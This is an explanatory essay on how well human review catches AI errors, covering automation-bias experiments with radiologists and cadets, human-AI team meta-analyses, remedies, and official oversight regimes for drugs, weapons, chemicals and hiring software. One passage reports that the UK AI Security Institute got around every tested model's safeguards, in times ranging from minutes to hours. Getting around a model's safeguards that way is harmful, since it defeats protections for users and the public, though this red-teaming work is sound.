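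Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effect, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

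| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and to about 18% of those with a correct one. At these rates, if they reviewed 1,000 decisions from a system with a 5% error rate, about 195 would end up wrong. This estimate is rough, because radiologists often disagree about these ratings, and a product that errs in 12 of 40 cases is probably worse than one a hospital would buy.

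*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment on breast imaging, also found that training protects against automation bias. The odds of this bias were about a tenth as high among doctors with more training as among those with less. But the experiment had only about 20 trainee radiologists, who read text descriptions instead of images.

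### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic of review, since a more accurate system leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

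Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an analysis of experiments with generative AI that used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 comparisons that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

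*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access gained very little from the good advice available to them.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular review. The experiments differ greatly, and some measured speed or creative quality instead of errors. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because when the two are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment will partly have been lucky. Still, the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies, which is a reason not to assume that adding a person to an accurate system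 will reduce its errors.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study automation bias in security decisions (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot.

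Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, in the easier rounds where people could see enough to check the recommendation. After adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the survey group (15.0% to 21.3%).

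Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups may still have differed in other ways, and they took the test three years apart.

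The cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying on such labels would be a good habit if they were accurate, but the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the label could not help the cadets tell which ones were.

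The experiment does not give a clear rate for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets did this in 44.4% of trials, but the number of trials suggests that the researchers counted nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which a cadet's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change.

Rejecting a correct output can be just as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

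### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets a person verify the answer. In one example, an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze. A person given only that answer has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

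An explanation can help people check a system's answer without showing how the system found it. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness to the system's reasoning largely irrelevant for checking answers, although it still matters to someone looking for faults in the model. A faithful heat map may show exactly which words led a program to call a review fake, but the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake.

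Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Verifiability may not explain the difference, because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

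*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test because it varied the effort required within one task. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. With an explanation, people accepted fewer wrong answers on harder mazes but just as many on easy ones. The improvement was larger when the explanation was easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

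Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If a chemist needs an hour to analyse an X-ray pattern and 50 minutes to check an AI system's analysis, she may well skip the check. If the system plots the calculated pattern over the measured one, she can see a missing peak in seconds. An officer could compare a target's label with a recent, dated photograph. A heat map of a molecule saves a chemist much less work, because she still needs an assay to find out whether it is active.

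The evidence supports the claim fairly well as far as it concerns explanations, but people may not check an answer even when checking is easy. The aircraft in the easier rounds took only a few seconds to check, yet members of the public still switched to wrong answers. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This need not contradict Fok and Weld, because an explanation that makes people trust an accurate system will raise their scores even if they check nothing.

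### Remedies and their measured effects

Some designers make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw its formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not. But this remedy can also make people reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", meaning measures that make people think before they accept an answer, such as having them wait for the explanation. People accepted less wrong advice but also less correct advice, so their overall performance did not improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises the research on such measures in the same way. In the review arithmetic, both $c$ and $f$ rise, which may be worthwhile for an air strike but not for a cheap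 assay.

Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict has worked better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's language model Gemini were accurate. Some had help from an AI fact-checker, and different groups saw different parts of its output. The researchers looked at the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

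When the system's verdict was correct, people who saw its search results and quotations but not the verdict were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, these scores were 64.0% and 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. People who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, reaching 86% in one group, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

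When the researchers returned to the same pool of people after they had practised more, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. This fits the argument about effort, because people who have become good at finding evidence save less work when they are given it. Seeing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence score lowered the practised people's accuracy.

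Showing uncertainty therefore seems to be a weak remedy, at least when the verdict appears beside it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a related idea by showing people an AI system's two most likely answers to 122 questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose on the 46 questions the AI had got right but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer.

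Confidence scores were more useful for deciding which cases people should check. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of sentences. On the 280 sentences with its lowest confidence scores, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% if the people had seen the evidence. However, about 125 of the fact-checker's 236 errors were among the other sentences, which nobody would check. An error about a target made with high confidence would escape review in the same way.

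*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent has made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

The evidence for training is less direct. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, practice was followed by a rise of 7.6 points, though the people measured before and after may not all have been the same. They also cite research suggesting that people work better with an AI system after training on its strengths and weaknesses. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that gave people short descriptions of an AI system's failure patterns and measured how many errors they detected. This approach is promising because it tells people where to look, as the message about odd apartments did, but it can't prepare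 them for a failure that nobody has found yet.

Testers can also plant errors among the real outputs. This might keep reviewers alert, since a review that Kahn and colleagues quote found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. That evidence is indirect, and reviewers who know about the test may learn to recognise the planted cases.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring a review. If reviewers catch 24 of 60 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 28% and 53%. Testers also need cases they know are correct. If reviewers overturn 9 of 300 correct outputs, the true rate of wrongly overturned outputs is probably between 1.4% and 5.6%. In the opening example, review does harm if that rate is above 2.1%, so even 300 cases are too few to tell whether it helps. Testers can plant bad explanations too. *Explainable deep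 learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how researchers shuffled the reasons attached to an AI system's insulin doses without telling the clinicians.

### From doctors and cadets to chemists and officers

Direct evidence about the people who check targets is scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were student cadets who faced no danger. Serving officers may have more experience, but they may also be tired, under orders to keep pace, or bound by procedures that require them to trust the system. In the easier rounds, the cadets had all the information they needed to check the answer. An officer who sees only a label and an old image has less information, so the cadets' results may overstate how well officers catch errors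 in that kind of review.

Unlike the doctors in these experiments, chemists can usually order another measurement and wait for the result, so they should catch more errors in the compounds they test, though perhaps no more in the ones they reject because of a score. The experiments on radiologists give some reason to think that expertise will reduce automation bias without removing it. The test of Dara on X-ray patterns can't settle this, because the expert had seen Dara's suggestions.

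Laboratory records will not fill the gap if they contain only approvals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that a record of accepted and rejected results does not show whether the reviewer could tell good from bad. Researchers could test this by giving crystallographers a set of X-ray patterns with an AI system's identifications, including some that neutron measurements had already shown to be wrong. One group would see only the system's answer, and another would see every combination of compounds that fits the pattern. The researchers would count the errors each group caught and the correct identifications it rejected.

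## Whether official and independent reviews work in practice

Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted the agency's decisions on 302 new drugs that companies submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them on the first attempt and nearly three quarters in the end. It does turn drugs down, but refusals alone can't show that it turns down the right ones.

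Nicholas Downing and colleagues looked for the opposite mistake. Of 222 new treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 (32%) later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. Some of these harms were probably too rare for any trial to detect, so 32% is not the agency's error rate.

Most other reviews leave much less to count:

| Review | What triggers it | What reviewers see | What they can stop | Public evidence of success |
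|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of a drug | A request to test it in people or sell it | Laboratory, animal and human results | Trials and sales | Approvals, refusals and later safety problems |
| Legal review of a weapon | A state's plan to develop or acquire it | Whatever the armed force supplies | Acquisition, or some uses | Almost none |
| Pentagon approval of an autonomous weapon | The start of development, then fielding | Plans, test results and legal advice | Either stage, unless an official waives the review | Almost none |
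| US review of a new chemical | A plan to manufacture it commercially | Its structure, expected uses and any existing tests | Manufacture, or some uses | Little on whether it catches hazards |
| New York audit of hiring software | An employer's use of the software | Selection rates by sex and race | Nothing directly | Studies of compliance |

### One model through the FDA's seven steps

The FDA reviews a drug whether a chemist or a neural network designed it. It also has to assess models that supply some of the evidence about the drug. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, describes seven steps for doing this. Its main example is a hypothetical "Drug A", which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants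 to use a model to identify participants who can safely go home instead.

The company first states the question, which is who doesn't need to spend the night in hospital. It then defines the context of use. The model will predict each person's risk from laboratory values and other facts recorded before the dose, and that prediction alone will determine who goes home.

The third step is to rate the model's risk, which combines model influence (how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong answer would be). Both are high for Drug A, because the decision rests on the model alone and a mistake could leave someone at home without treatment. In the FDA's other example, a camera system checks how full a factory's vials are. A wrong volume could also be serious, but the factory measures a sample from every batch, so the model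 has little influence and the FDA rates the risk as medium. The makers of Drug A could similarly lower the model's influence by adding a blood test, but the reaction would be just as dangerous.

In the fourth step, the company plans how to show that the model is good enough. The plan describes the model's design, its training data and the tests. The tests should use data that was not used in development, perhaps from a different trial. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA wants stricter criteria for riskier models but gives no numbers. Suppose the model labels 300 past participants as low-risk and none of them had the reaction. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about five reactions at home if the new trial sends 500 people home. The company and the FDA would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

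The fifth step is to carry out the plan, and the sixth is to report the results and any departures from the plan. In the seventh, the company or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, collect more data, test more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model or give up this use of it.

The FDA's procedure relies on testing and records. The agency asks how developers built the model, but doesn't ask them to explain each output. That suits Drug A, because researchers can compare the model's predictions with what happened to real patients. One weakness is that the company makes the first assessment of its own model's risk. It may also keep the final report until the FDA asks for it, such as during an inspection, so the agency encourages companies to discuss their plans early.

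### A draft that leaves out discovery

Henderson (2026), in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, notes that the FDA's guidance on AI in drug development was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also described it as a draft in mid-2026. Even a final version would contain recommendations that companies need not follow if they comply with the law in another way.

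Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's work on AI. The FDA's drug centre plans further guidance on checking AI software used in manufacturing and clinical research, but is not bound to issue it, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

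The draft explicitly excludes drug discovery, so a company doesn't have to show the FDA why a network ranked one molecule above another, or how many good molecules it missed. This is reasonable for patient safety, since the molecule still has to pass every later test. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s 2024 paper on AI does cover discovery, but generally treats it as low-risk because a poor choice mainly harms the developer.

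The draft doesn't apply when chemists use a toxicity model to choose which molecules to make, but it does apply if the company later submits the same model's predictions as evidence that a drug is safe enough for volunteers. Such submissions may become more common. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes an FDA rule that counts computer modelling as a form of nonclinical testing, alongside animal studies. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections. It adds no new testing requirements, and the FDA says animal studies may remain important for complex toxic effects. But where a prediction replaces an animal test, the molecule gets one fewer independent check and the model's influence rises.

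In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets them out in about two pages of short statements. They call for a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, traceable records of data and decisions, and regular re-evaluation. Developers should also assess the complete system, including how people interact with it. This is useful because people often follow wrong advice, but the agencies give no test or pass mark for it. They tell developers to consider interpretability, explainability and predictive performance, without ranking them. The principles aren't binding, and the earliest phase they name is nonclinical work, which comes after discovery.

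A more detailed international guideline, ICH M15, followed later in January. According to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), it covers AI models used in drug development, and under it developers are expected to disclose the limits of a model's explainability.

The FDA's drug centre had handled more than 500 submissions with AI components by the end of 2023. This is good evidence that reviewers see such models, but it doesn't show how many faulty ones they caught. The agency could find out by giving reviewers some reports with planted mistakes, such as patients who appear in both the training and the test data, and counting how many they notice.

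### Lawyers who review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but by the usual estimate only about 20 are known to have a procedure for reviewing new weapons. Others may review them in secret or only occasionally. The United States has not joined, but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

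The reviewers usually work for the government that wants the weapon. They can reject it or attach conditions, such as using it only at sea. The treaty does not tell states how to organise a review or require them to publish the result, and no international body checks the reviews. If a state has never rejected a weapon, outsiders can't tell whether its lawyers are lenient, because careful engineering could produce the same record.

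A lawyer can judge whether a poison or a blinding laser is lawful largely from what it is designed to do. Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful also depends on how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what conditions. The legal review therefore can't be more reliable than the tests it is based on, and a retrained weapon may need a new review.

### The Pentagon's rules

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, and must test them again if the system changes, including through machine learning.

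Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts some weapons from this approval, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against fast attacks. The exemption would probably cover much of what the Patriot missile system does, even though a Patriot killed the crew of a friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review.

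Congress has asked for yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the reports list refusals and waivers as well as approvals, members could begin to judge how strict the approval process is. They would still need to compare the approved weapons' test results with their performance in the field.

The rules may be changing. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the president gave this order in June. Bloomberg reported that a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions and warns that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The definition matters because it determines which weapons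 senior officials review.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a December memo that set deadlines for a command Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed. A month earlier, Hegseth had moved to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). A shorter process may only remove duplicated paperwork, but it does more harm if it removes time that testers need.

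In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of major weapons and report the results independently of the people who buy them. A major programme can't normally go into full production until the office has reported, though officials may proceed after a bad report. Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying that an internal review had found redundant work. The armed services still conduct their own tests, but fewer independent people now examine whether those tests resemble war, and AI is making that harder to judge.

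### Is target-nomination software a weapon?

A program that recommends a building to an officer as a target may escape these reviews because it does not fire anything. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, and software that runs on a separate computer and only makes suggestions may not count as part of one. If it does count, the weapon generally still doesn't need the senior officials' approval as long as an operator selects the targets, because the directive classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds and prioritises the targets first.

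The phrase "means or method of warfare" in Article 36 is broader than "weapon". The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision-support systems that affect how armed forces meet their legal duties. Critics can reply that maps and radios affect targeting too, and that lawyers can't review every piece of office software. A sensible limit would be to review software whose output can change whom the armed force attacks. This would clearly include Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, and Maven when it nominates targets, but not a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

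The FDA's two ratings would work well for such a review. The decision consequence of nominating a target is always high. The software's influence is high if an officer sees only its label, and lower if analysts must confirm the target from a recent photograph before anyone attacks. A lawyer could approve the software only for use with that confirmation.

American targeting doctrine may be moving towards giving AI more influence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting rules that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. A chapter of the rules on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the document does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always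 in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Outsiders can't easily check that statement against the rules, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act imposes some of the world's most detailed documentation and oversight duties, but Article 2 exempts much of materials design, drug discovery and war. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a company runs them. If a police force uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

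Paragraph 6 excludes systems and models, and their output, if developers built them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A network that proposes crystals to a laboratory would normally qualify, as would many programs that propose molecules. A general-purpose chatbot would not, even if a chemist uses it for research. Even without this exclusion, the Act's strictest duties wouldn't apply to proposing molecules, because that isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) says that most uses of AI in the life of a medicine aren't on the list either.

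The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, which do not yet apply, include technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Providers must also design these systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. An officer checking targets could benefit from all of these measures, but the duties exclude military uses because EU member states have kept control of national security. Excluding laboratory research is easier to defend, since a wrong prediction there is normally tested by experiment before it can affect the public.

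A court may examine a product after it has caused harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, courts presume a product defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A claimant who struggles with a system's complexity must still show that a defect is likely. Crowell & Moring warn that courts will presume a defect if a manufacturer can't explain an AI system's output, but the directive is narrower than that.

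American courts can also refuse AI-assisted evidence. In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, the judge excluded an expert's valuation report that the expert could not adequately explain or validate.

### From a predicted crystal to a product

Journal reviewers are often the first outsiders to examine a claim about a new material. They may examine it again after publication, as the A-Lab's correction shows, but they can't stop a company from selling the material.

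In the United States, a company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts to manufacture a new chemical commercially, and the agency can forbid or restrict the chemical. In the EU, companies must register a substance if they make or import at least a tonne of it a year, and they must provide more safety data for larger amounts. Small quantities for research are largely exempt in both places, so most predicted compounds never reach a regulator.

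These officials check for danger to people and the environment, not whether the atoms are in the predicted places or whether a battery made from the material will last. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of the American notices included health or safety test data. Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency often estimate the hazard from similar chemicals, with the help of computer models. There are few similar chemicals to compare a novel compound with, so a computer model may end up estimating the safety of a compound that another model proposed.

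It is mostly up to customers to check how well a new material performs. A battery maker, for example, can charge and discharge it thousands of times before buying it in bulk. Aviation is stricter. American rules require manufacturers to show by experience or tests that important aircraft materials are suitable, so an explanation of the model that proposed an alloy would not satisfy them.

### An audit law that few employers visibly followed

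New York City has produced some of the best evidence on whether a law that requires AI audits works. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law on software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer who relies on such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates, for each sex and racial group,

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the software selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group}}$$

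If the software selects 40% of men and 25% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is about 0.63. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the software, although a rejected applicant might sue under discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, or about 5%, and 13 of the notices the law also requires. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An investigator who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.

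The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied on complaints, and received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, much as people near an air strike rarely know what software nominated the target.

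None of these figures measures the quality of the published audits. An employer could comply fully and still publish an audit that misses serious discrimination, for example against disabled applicants, whom the required calculation leaves out.

### Audits that found faults

Outside auditors have found serious faults when they chose their own tests. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph, and published the error rates. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again the following year, along with two others.

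| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The high error rates at the two newly tested companies suggest that the improvement was not due to general progress in the field alone. Five companies are too few to be sure, and the other three may have improved more on this set of photographs than on others. Still, the auditors found a fault, the companies changed their products, and a second measurement confirmed the change. The auditors only needed to be able to run the programs, and they relied on publicity instead of legal power.

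Outside checks of the companies that build the largest AI models are newer. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission gained powers to enforce in August 2026. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, whose proposed levels of assurance go well beyond current practice, launched the institute AVERI to promote outside audits of these companies.

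The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that outsiders can find faults in such models. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get around the safeguards of one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is evidence that safeguards improved, though it does not show that the testing caused the improvement. The institute depends on companies for early access and can't block a release.

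The best experiment on auditors' independence is Esther Duflo and colleagues' study of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%.

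The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also depended on a measurement that another engineer could repeat. A drug regulator or a materials company could copy the whole arrangement by assigning the laboratories that retest compounds. A defence ministry could assign security-cleared testers, pay them from a separate budget, and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests, without publishing the results.
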